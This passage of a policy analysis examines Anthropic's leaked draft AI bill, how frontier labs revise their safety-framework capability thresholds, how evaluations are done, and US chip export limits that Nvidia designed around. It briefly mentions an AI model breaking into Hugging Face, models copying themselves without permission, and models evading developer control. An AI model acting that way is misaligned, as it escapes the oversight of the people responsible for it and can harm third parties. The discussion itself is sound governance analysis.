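Anthropic (2026) published its own proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, in June. Under it, developers of the most capable models would test them for catastrophic risks, bring in external evaluators and answer to the government. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, Anthropic wanted the coverage criteria reviewed at least once a year. It also wanted an eventual move from compute to capability thresholds, since it expected dangerous models to need less compute over time. To stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator, it proposed a system to rate evaluators and assign them to companies.

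On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A company spokesperson said the bill "represents the proposals" in the June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But the two documents differ on evaluators. Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves, and the developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding audit at the lowest price, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

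The draft also made it hard to stop a model. The government could do so only for an imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not require the court to weigh the harm of not stopping the model.

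The draft would have overridden the three state laws without giving the department power to set standards for evaluators or for a safe model. If advances in the technology made the rules outdated, only Congress could fix them. Hashim found this indefensible from a company whose co-founder, Jack Clark, had said that AI might be fully improving itself by the following year. But he thought the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and automated AI research.

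In September, the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other organisations had already asked Senate leaders for binding standards set by the government, independent audits and the preservation of state laws. Anthropic's draft only partly met the demand for independent audits, and it neither included binding government standards nor preserved state laws.

From the other side, David Sacks warned about the draft's effect on smaller companies. Its compute line was reportedly 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. At the cloud price of $2 an hour used earlier, a training run of that size costs roughly $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. His warning is therefore strong if compute alone determines who must hire evaluators, but much weaker if a company must also exceed a high revenue or spending line. A lower compute line also has the safety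 justification Anthropic gave in June, that dangerous models will need less compute.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the text translated the June ideas into legislative language, which congressional offices had asked to see, and that it left out some things the company wanted in law. He also called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that nobody's draft contains everything they want, but thinks it a bad sign that Anthropic offered this one as a starting point.

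### Protection from rivals or from the government

Sacks and the safety groups both accused Anthropic of serving itself, but they had different benefits in mind, and these would lead a company to support different bills. A company that wants protection from rivals should favour rules that cost entrants more than they cost the company, while one that wants protection from the government should favour rules that are cheap to comply with, predictable and hard to enforce against anyone.

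| Feature | Protection from rivals | Protection from the government | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | Low enough to cover entrants | High | Reportedly 10^25 |
| Evaluators | Few, licensed and expensive | Many, cheap and lenient | Self-certified |
| Power to stop a model | Broad, if rivals are likelier targets | Narrow, with a court in the way | Narrow, with a court in the way |
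| State laws | Kept, since many sets of rules burden small firms most | Replaced by one federal law | Replaced by one federal law |
| Later tightening | Easy | Hard | Only through Congress |

Most of the draft fits the second motive. Cheap evaluators and a court hearing before any ban would help a startup at least as much as they would help Anthropic. Only the compute threshold fits the first motive, and it also fits the stated danger.

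Hashim quotes Mowshowitz, who concluded that Anthropic feared having rules enforced against itself more than it worried about whether the government could enforce them on everyone. Hashim adds that the Trump administration had targeted the company, which could make it sincerely wary of giving the Commerce Department full discretion. That wariness would explain the court hearing, but it explains the self-certified evaluators less well, since Anthropic had proposed a remedy for lenient evaluators only four months before.

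The draft shows that Anthropic was willing to circulate a proposal for weaker oversight than it had publicly recommended. It does not show whether the company wanted weaker oversight or thought Congress would pass nothing stronger. Either way, the effect would have resembled corrosive capture. The draft gives little support to the older charge that Anthropic uses safety rules to keep out startups.

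### The other companies

OpenAI made a similar offer in June. The proposal would write the main state requirements into federal law, override the states and strengthen CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary by the Institute for Security and Technology, questions the reliance of OpenAI's blueprint on a new industry of private assessors. It suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories. Hashim and colleagues report that by early December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, were calling for standards to keep people in control of AI.

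Google and Meta, which both opposed California's SB 1047, spend far more on lobbying than OpenAI or Anthropic. Federal disclosures for 2024 show about $24 million for Meta and more than $10 million for Google, against about $1.8 million for OpenAI and $0.7 million for Anthropic. Those totals cover every subject, including privacy and antitrust, and predate all of these bills. Still, the gap makes it unlikely that Anthropic could write the rules over the objections of its larger competitors.

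Investors and companies have since put larger sums into elections. In 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million that opposes state AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Andreessen Horowitz has a commercial reason to resist low thresholds, because it owns stakes in many of the startups they would cover. It has also invested in OpenAI, so it gains from weak rules for large developers too.

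OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic's draft, the June discussion draft and the July FRONTIER Act would all have overridden state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework so far but thought it would do net harm by displacing the states. None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws, so the companies are now further from getting the override they proposed.

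### What the newest bills would do to entrants

The revised FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Trahan is still talking to Obernolte, who has not formally joined the bill. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This design is the closest of the three to a classic barrier to entry, because an incumbent can keep selling its approved models while it waits for a decision on the next one, and an entrant may have nothing else to sell.

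The SAFE AI Act comes from Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. It would have government evaluators test models before developers use them, even internally. If taxpayers paid for the tests, an entrant would not have to pay a private evaluator, and no developer could shop for a lenient one. Most of the measures would start only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem.

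The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast developers' models grow in capability, or the resources that go into them. Whether this protected incumbents would depend on how the agency defined the limit. If every developer could at most double its training compute each year, and the leader did so, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute could have no more than a tenth of it five years later. A ceiling on each developer's total compute would hold back the leader first and let the others catch up.

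## Capability thresholds that developers write for themselves

The state laws and the July FRONTIER Act use compute, revenue and spending to determine which developers must have a safety framework. They leave most of the framework's content to the developer, including the capability thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards, so a company doesn't need to lobby anyone over those thresholds.

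### How a safety framework works

A framework starts from a named danger, such as a small group making a biological weapon. The developer sets a capability threshold by describing the abilities that would let a model make that danger much worse. It then tests new models against this description and applies the promised safeguards to any that reach the threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. In June 2026 the company tested Claude Mythos 5 for this. Specialists in biological defence tried to plan attacks with the model's help, and automated tests checked whether it could design DNA fragments that would evade screening by companies that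 make DNA to order. Anthropic says in the model's system card (the technical report that accompanies it) that it is hard to be fully confident whether the model reaches the lower threshold, so the company treated it as if it did.

The safeguards include separate programs, called classifiers, that block dangerous requests and answers, as well as security measures against theft of the model. Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Claude Fable, which has strict safeguards and is open to everyone, and as Claude Mythos, which has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted users.

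METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of twelve companies. All twelve frameworks include a process for updating them, but only eight give conditions for halting development, and only seven cover elicitation, a tester's effort to bring out everything a model can do.

### One danger, three thresholds

The three leading American developers define the biological danger differently.

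| Company and wording | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | "Significantly help" people with basic training to make and use known weapons | "Functionally substitute" for the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High": "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices in creating known threats | "Critical": enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without people |
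| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Help for actors with low to medium resources that causes "additional expected harm at severe scale" | None |

Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current on 2 December. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April, when the company also added "tracked capability levels" in some domains. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026.

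A model that greatly speeds up a team of weapons experts but could not replace any of them would be below Anthropic's higher threshold. It could cross OpenAI's if the team would have failed without it. Whether it crossed Google DeepMind's, as worded, would depend on how much harm such teams are likely to do. The three companies could therefore reach different conclusions from the same test results, even if all three were honest.

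### Revisions since 2023

Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It has revised the policy eight times since. These were the changes that mattered most for its thresholds and commitments:

| Date | Change | Anthropic's stated reason |
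|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Stopped using tests fixed in advance; extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six | Tests go out of date, and short deadlines made for rushed work |
| March 2025 | Stopped promising to define the next level's tests before reaching the current level | Thresholds do not fall into neat levels |
| May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard | Attackers are more likely to trick a model than steal it |
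| February 2026 | Stopped promising to keep its own risk acceptable whatever rivals do | One company's pause might leave the field to less careful ones |
| May 2026 | Reworded the threshold for new weapons | To match the real danger more closely |
| July 2026 | Narrowed the threshold for automated AI research | To capture only the start of runaway self-improvement |

Anthropic's old policy required a safety margin, so that tests would give warning well before a model reached a threshold. The company revised the policy in October 2024 partly because it had found that nobody could yet predict such margins reliably. But Anthropic (2026) records that the company had just broken several of its own rules. It had finished one round of tests three days late, left out some basic elicitation techniques, and run tests in one area that were not designed to establish the margin. The revision relaxed both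 the deadline and the margin. The lapses were small and Anthropic disclosed them, but a regulated firm can't normally extend a deadline it has missed.

The May 2025 change looks more convenient, because it made the security standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic first released a model under that standard. The company supported the change with an argument about who was likely to attack, but cited no new finding.

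The February 2026 change was the largest. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and that it would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument is serious, but Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen. Two weeks earlier, it had written that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic therefore gave up the commitment just as it was becoming more likely to bind.

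OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework in late 2023. According to The Decoder, in April 2025 it reduced the framework's capability levels to two, High and Critical, and moved some less understood dangers, such as models copying themselves without permission, into a separate research category. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it wanted a sharper focus on the risks that matter most.

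Test results drove some of OpenAI's later decisions. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and that a successor scored 76% in November. OpenAI then began planning as though every new model could reach High, which committed it to more safeguards. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in its forthcoming Astra model. Eleven days later the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had good safety reasons to revise the document, because an upcoming model had just approached the highest threshold and another of its models had broken into Hugging Face, but it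 also had a product to release.

Google DeepMind lists four versions of its framework, from May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. Google DeepMind (2025) said the September 2025 changes were meant to identify the threats that need the strictest measures. A review in the newsletter Frontier Risk, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the latest version an improvement but criticizes it for still relying on the company's internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

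### When a rival does less

OpenAI's 2025 revision also let the company "adjust" its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections, as reported in *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

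Anthropic now lists the situations in which it will hold back. If it has an extremely capable model and "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, but can't yet match their protections itself. Anthropic acknowledges that it will seldom have either kind of evidence, because developers keep their most advanced work secret. It says it may also pause in other circumstances, but doesn't promise to.

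ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company policies, mentions no equivalent clause in its description of Google DeepMind's framework. Google DeepMind does say that its security measures have their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them.

Each clause is defensible by itself, since a company that loses all its customers to a careless rival has not made anyone safer, but the clauses are fragile in combination. If one developer releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards, and Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors lapses because not all of them are careful anymore. An entrant could start this chain as easily as an incumbent. A legal minimum that applied to all developers would remove the excuse for lowering safeguards in response to a rival.

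### A threshold reworded two weeks before a release

The clearest case for suspicion is Anthropic's May 2026 change to its threshold for new weapons, made two weeks before it released Mythos 5. In April, the threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources. From 26 May, it covered only models that could "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts such a team would otherwise need to recruit.

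The company judged that Mythos 5 did not meet the new threshold, though it called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It also judged that the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially improve their chances of developing a new weapon, which sounds a lot like significant help. In its August report, the company accepted that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift without meeting the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

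Even so, Mythos 5 might not have crossed the old threshold, which covered only weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The rewording also made the test stricter in one respect, by including weapons that could do comparable damage.

The change also didn't spare Anthropic much work at the time. Crossing the threshold would have committed the company to extending its existing protections to more uses, and it added new biology classifiers to the public version anyway. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August the company cut the number of biology requests the classifiers blocked by about 85%. Anthropic had said at launch that it made the classifiers broad so that it could release the model sooner, and that it would refine them later. Harmless and dangerous research can also look alike. Anthropic gives the example of captopril,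 a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed from snake venom.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the rewording among its policy changes, and the company published a marked-up comparison of the two texts. Outsiders can therefore see the problem, but they can't tell what motivated the change. The new wording may well describe the danger better, but Anthropic alone could decide to adopt it, and it did so when a model was close to meeting the old description.

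The July change to the threshold for automated AI research could have wider effects. Under the April text, a model reached the threshold if AI had plausibly doubled the pace of progress compared with what people would have achieved without it. Progress must now also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate Anthropic had seen before AI contributed much. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its former pace without AI, and AI tools restore it. That doubling could have met the April threshold, but it does not meet the July one.

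Anthropic explains the choice by saying that a steady pace gives little reason to expect runaway acceleration. However, this threshold also defines which models count as "highly capable". For those models, the company must get an outside review if it heavily redacts its report, and it promises to delay in the situations described above. Narrowing the definition therefore narrowed these commitments too. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) disputes the company's view that Mythos 5.2 falls below the threshold, citing METR's estimate that AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3.

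### Why measurement is contestable

Testers use substitute tasks to measure how much a model could help with a biological weapon, because they can't build the weapon itself. In one exercise with Mythos 5, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Three of the six biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams that had one.

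Anthropic considered this the strongest single sign that the model could replace rare experts. But if the two kinds of team had been equally good, at least two non-specialist teams would have come out on top by chance about one time in five. Six teams are too few to show whether the specialists' advantage disappeared.

The November 2026 judgement on Mythos 5.2 is similar. Mowshowitz quotes the system card's results. In one exercise on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the time allowed without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no team had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

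Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the higher biology threshold, and Mowshowitz agrees. But he complains that nobody knows what result would have led to the opposite conclusion, and he doubts that the method will catch a sudden jump in capability in advance. This difficulty goes back to October 2024, when Anthropic gave up tests fixed in advance. It had a good reason, because a fixed test can miss a new danger or flag a harmless model. However, outsiders can no longer check a decision against a number. A company could also understate a model's ability by putting less effort into elicitation, which is hard to detect from outside.

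Hacking is easier to measure, since a model either takes over a test network or doesn't. On 1 December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so. The institute said the result supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

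This is much stronger evidence than a panel of graders can provide, but the test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result shows what the models can do under those conditions, but it is weaker evidence of what a customer could get them to do to a company with an alert security team. The rating is more credible because it went against OpenAI's interest in a quick release, although a reputation for exceptional hacking ability may attract some customers.

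Public benchmarks are even weaker. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software problems, was for a time the standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI. Models had seen some of the problems during training, which raised their scores, and many of the tests that OpenAI checked rejected correct answers, which lowered them. A developer that wanted to rebut the EU's presumption of systemic risk could choose a benchmark that rejects correct answers.

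### When the law enforces a firm's own threshold

Laws in California, New York and Illinois require large developers to follow their published frameworks, so a company can no longer legally announce safeguards and then skip them. But the company still sets its own threshold, and the state has no say over whether it is too high. In the French labour example, this would be like letting each employer choose the headcount at which a works council becomes compulsory and then count its own employees.

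California also lets a developer change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Enforcement gives companies a reason to promise less, because a violation is much easier to prove against a company that promised to stop at a particular test score than against one that promised only to "make a strong argument" for safety. Anthropic moved from specific controls to arguments less than two months after California's law took effect. It attributed this to the difficulty of specifying controls for future models, and no evidence shows that the law prompted the change.

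Anthropic and OpenAI now have separate documents for regulators. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and uses a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk tiers for hacking, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. A company with two documents can be ambitious in one without creating legal risk in the other, and the better-known document may not be the one a state enforces. The split made no difference for biology, since Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 uses the reworded definition under both documents.

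### Who else could set the threshold

A government institute has the best claim to set capability thresholds where the danger is a weapon. It can use classified intelligence about who is trying to build one, and it doesn't profit when a model is released. The British institute has also shown that a public body can design tests hard enough to separate one generation of models from the next. But an institute without legal powers depends on companies for early access and must recruit from the same small pool of experts as they do, so it has reason to avoid offending those companies. Ministers who want a national champion may also pressure it, much as France and Germany defended Mistral and Aleph Alpha during the EU negotiations.

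Licensed verifiers, which some of the federal bills would use, could bring in more expertise and wouldn't depend on a single agency's budget. METR's outside review of Anthropic's February report is a good model in one respect, because METR (2026) published its review of the text it first received alongside an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's changes, so readers could see what the criticism had altered. Verifiers could still be captured, since one that wants to be hired again may accept a generous threshold. Anthropic's own rules say that reviewers should not depend entirely on it and similar companies for their revenue and reputation. Verifiers also wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that companies write their own thresholds, if they could only check whether a company had met its own threshold.

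Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a third arrangement in 2026, a standards body funded by the industry. Developers have the money and most of the technical knowledge, and such a body could revise a threshold faster than a legislature could. American stockbrokers already fund a regulator, FINRA, under the supervision of a federal agency. But the largest developers would presumably pay most of the cost. If payment brought votes, they could set thresholds just above their own models, or require tests that only they had the staff to run. A levy set by formula, seats for entrants and outside experts, and a government veto would reduce that risk. Without these safeguards, an industry body would give incumbents more control over entrants than they have today, when each company's thresholds bind only itself.

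Outside checks would also help with the safeguards that a threshold triggers. The Next Web reports that for eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on about 133 million exchanges between its models and contractors. The company found no clearly concerning misuse and disclosed the gap itself, but its February report had missed the gap. The trust that oversees Anthropic can demand an outside review of these reports but had not done so by August.

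### What evaluations cost an entrant

Developers rarely publish what their evaluations cost, but the UK institute's median cost for having GPT-6.2 Astra attack its hardest network was $168. An automated test therefore costs very little to run once somebody has built it.

Human trials cost more. The crop-disease exercise took twelve people 16 hours each, or 192 hours of work, which comes to about $38,000 at an assumed $200 an hour. If a full set of biology trials costs ten times as much, or about $380,000, that is about 0.3% of the $140 million estimated earlier for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, and 2.7% of the $14 million for a smaller developer's run of 10^25. Even the higher share would hardly keep a serious company out of the market. These figures leave out the cost of designing the tests, which an established developer can spread over many models.

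Time may matter more to an entrant than money. Few people can judge a plan for a biological weapon. A large developer can keep such experts on contract between releases, but an entrant has to delay its only product while it finds them.

The safeguards that follow a positive result probably cost much more than the tests. For models that could help create new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly at the fourth of five levels defined by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. That level is meant to withstand most operations by leading state hackers, and Anthropic does not promise to reach it unilaterally. If a legislature made the recommendation compulsory, an entrant would need that security as soon as its first model crossed the threshold, while incumbents could build on security teams they already have. In its policy, Anthropic asks that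 any rule on which developers must submit risk analyses spare smaller ones unnecessary work. A regulator could cheaply spare them the tests by running these itself on every model that might be dangerous, but exempting them from the safeguards would leave dangerous models exposed.

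## US export controls on AI chips: products designed to the limit

The United States also sets numerical thresholds for the chips that developers train models on. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence to sell the fastest AI chips to China, and a chip's specifications determine whether it needs one. Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, has repeatedly designed products for China that fall just below the threshold. The government publishes its limits and Nvidia publishes its specifications, so outsiders can check how close each product came.

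The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the controls. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the bureau justified them by saying that China was using advanced chips to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. The bureau would refuse most licence applications for China.

### How the rules measure a chip

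The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = T × B

Here T is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, and B is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip usually runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, so T × B stays about the same. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, performs 296 trillion, for a TPP of 296 × 8 = 2,368.

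Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H100 and H20 both measure 814 square millimetres, so their densities are 15,832 / 814 = 19.4 and 2,368 / 814 = 2.9. A density limit stops a seller from avoiding the TPP limit by splitting a powerful chip into several small ones.

Two other specifications matter in practice. Link speed is how fast a chip exchanges data with neighbouring chips, which is important when thousands of chips train one model. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip reads its own memory, which often limits how fast a trained model can answer users.

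| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800, for China | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800, for China | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20, for China | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 |

### The A800 and H800

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it reached both a processing limit of 4,800 on the scale now called TPP and a data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second (ArentFox Schiff, *Summary of ECCN Changes*, 2022). The A100, then Nvidia's standard AI chip, was 4% over the first limit and exactly at the second, so the government evidently set the limits to catch it.

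The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia needed to change only one. In November 2022, a month after the rule, it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its link slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 followed in early 2023 with the full processing speed of the H100, more than three times the limit.

A slower link makes large training runs less efficient, but good engineers can work around much of the loss. DeepSeek trained V3, the model from which it made R1, on 2,048 H800s in less than two months. Nvidia had legally sold such chips after redesigning them to meet the export limits, and that redesign contributed to one of China's best-known models.

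Nvidia openly designed the A800 to stay within the export limits. It said the chip met the government's test and that buyers could not reprogram it to exceed the limits. Nothing suggests that Nvidia had helped to choose the limits, which cost it sales of its best products.

### Three chips under three lines

In October 2023 the US government dropped the link-speed condition and added one based on performance density. According to Export Compliance Daily, the government wanted to catch chips that fell below the 2022 limits but were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. The new rule had two levels of control.

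| TPP | Performance density | Treatment of data-centre chips for China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, normally refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Notice to the government before export |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Notice to the government before export |

The A800 and H800 now both exceeded the threshold, but by November 2023 Nvidia had planned three replacements, each just below a different limit.

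| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Nearest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.1 | Density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 |

The H20 was 1.3% below its limit, the L20 about 2% and the L2 3.5%. The chips bunched just below their limits, as the French firms did at 49 employees, except that the chips really did change. None of the three required even a notice to the government.

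The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes industry's part in the redrafting. The bureau received 43 public comments and worked extensively on the new performance limits with its technical advisory committees, which include industry experts. One member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign and Chinese products would replace American ones. The bureau said it shared the concern about rules that bind only American firms, but it still widened the controls, so there is little sign that industry's advice weakened them.

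When other commenters asked for more time before new rules took effect, the bureau replied that a six-month delay to the 2022 rule would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. Yet Nvidia's redesign gave them about a year to buy A800s and H800s. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned chip companies in December 2023 that if they redesigned a chip around a limit, she would control it the very next day, but the government took 16 months to control the H20.

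### The H20 ban and its reversal

The H20 shows that a firm can keep the capabilities a rule doesn't measure. It has 15% of the H100's processing performance, so it is poor for training. At the same efficiency, DeepSeek's two-month run for V3 would have taken about a year on the same number of H20s. But the H20 has the H100's full link speed and about a fifth more memory bandwidth, so it is good at running models after training. This ability became more valuable once reasoning models began to use far more compute to answer each question.

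In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed, neither of which the published rules limited. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia, which had earned about $17 billion in China in its previous financial year, expected to write off up to $5.5 billion.

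Three months later the government changed its mind. Nvidia announced in July that officials had promised to grant the licences, shortly after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump. In August the company agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

This time the government changed its position while the H20 stayed the same. Huang's access to the president probably helped, but officials also linked the decision to trade talks in which the United States wanted Chinese rare-earth minerals. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that selling China a weaker chip would keep its developers dependent on American technology. The revenue share is harder to reconcile with the original reason for the ban, because a payment to the US Treasury does not keep a chip out of a supercomputer.

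### A limit drawn around existing products

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that the government would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. Five weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) implemented the decision. Exporters still need a licence, but the bureau now considers applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It still presumes that it will refuse applications for chips at or above either limit.

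The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, 15,832, which is about a quarter below the limit. The MI325X performs about 2,615 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 20,920, only 0.4% below the limit. Its memory bandwidth is 6,000 gigabytes a second. The bureau gave no technical derivation for the TPP limit or the bandwidth limit, and named both chips as examples of what it meant to allow. The president had chosen the products before the bureau set the limits.

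The earlier military reasons do not explain why a TPP of 4,800 was too dangerous to sell in 2023 and 15,832 was acceptable in 2026. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports that Trump cited American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said controls should change with technology. There is also a security argument for raising the limit. The rule aims to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's, and by 2026 Nvidia's B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, had replaced the H200 as its leading chip in the United States. If the purpose is to preserve a lead, the limit should rise as American chips improve. That policy is coherent, but the 2022 rule was meant to limit what the Chinese military could do.

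The rule is nevertheless better protected against redesign than its predecessors. China's total purchases of a chip, measured in TPP, may not exceed half the amount American customers have received of the same chip. A version made only for China would have no American sales, so its cap would be zero. The exporter must also explain any change in the chip's specifications since its launch and certify that sales to China will not delay American orders.

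The bureau also requires an American laboratory to test a sample from every shipment, so it does not rely on the seller's measurements. The laboratory can have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee, and the bureau can disqualify it at any time. The exporter seems free to choose among qualified laboratories, which leaves some room to look for a friendly one. But a false reading would be easy to expose, because any other laboratory could test the same chip.

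The government now earns a fee when it approves a sale, so the body that controls the threshold has a financial reason to keep it high.

### Nvidia's lobbying

Until recently, Nvidia spent little on federal lobbying. It reported about $640,000 in 2024, compared with Meta's $24 million. Its spending rose several-fold in 2025, but Huang's own meetings with the president and members of Congress probably had more influence than the increase.

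He has argued fairly consistently in public that export controls have failed, because they gave Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei a protected market and a reason to catch up. He also argues that if Chinese developers keep using Nvidia's chips and software, the world's AI will run on American technology. This argument serves Nvidia's interest in selling chips to China, though it could still be correct.

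China's response is evidence against part of the argument for selling it American chips. After the United States allowed H20 sales again in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. If China intends to replace American chips anyway, sales will give its developers more computing power without keeping them dependent for long. But a shortage of Nvidia chips does give Huawei more customers, and nobody can observe how fast Huawei would have improved without that shortage.

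In 2025 Nvidia also campaigned against the GAIN AI Act, a proposal to give American buyers priority over Chinese ones, and Congress left it out of that year's defence bill. The January 2026 rule then made a similar priority for American customers a condition of H200 sales, and Nvidia accepted this condition in return for access to the Chinese market.

The effect on Chinese laboratories is hard to estimate, partly because the limits changed often. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was access to advanced chips, not money. The company still produced a leading model with H800s. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024. The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, but comparing Chinese and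 American models cannot separate the effect of the limits from the effect of the gaps in them.

### The Diffusion Rule's tiers

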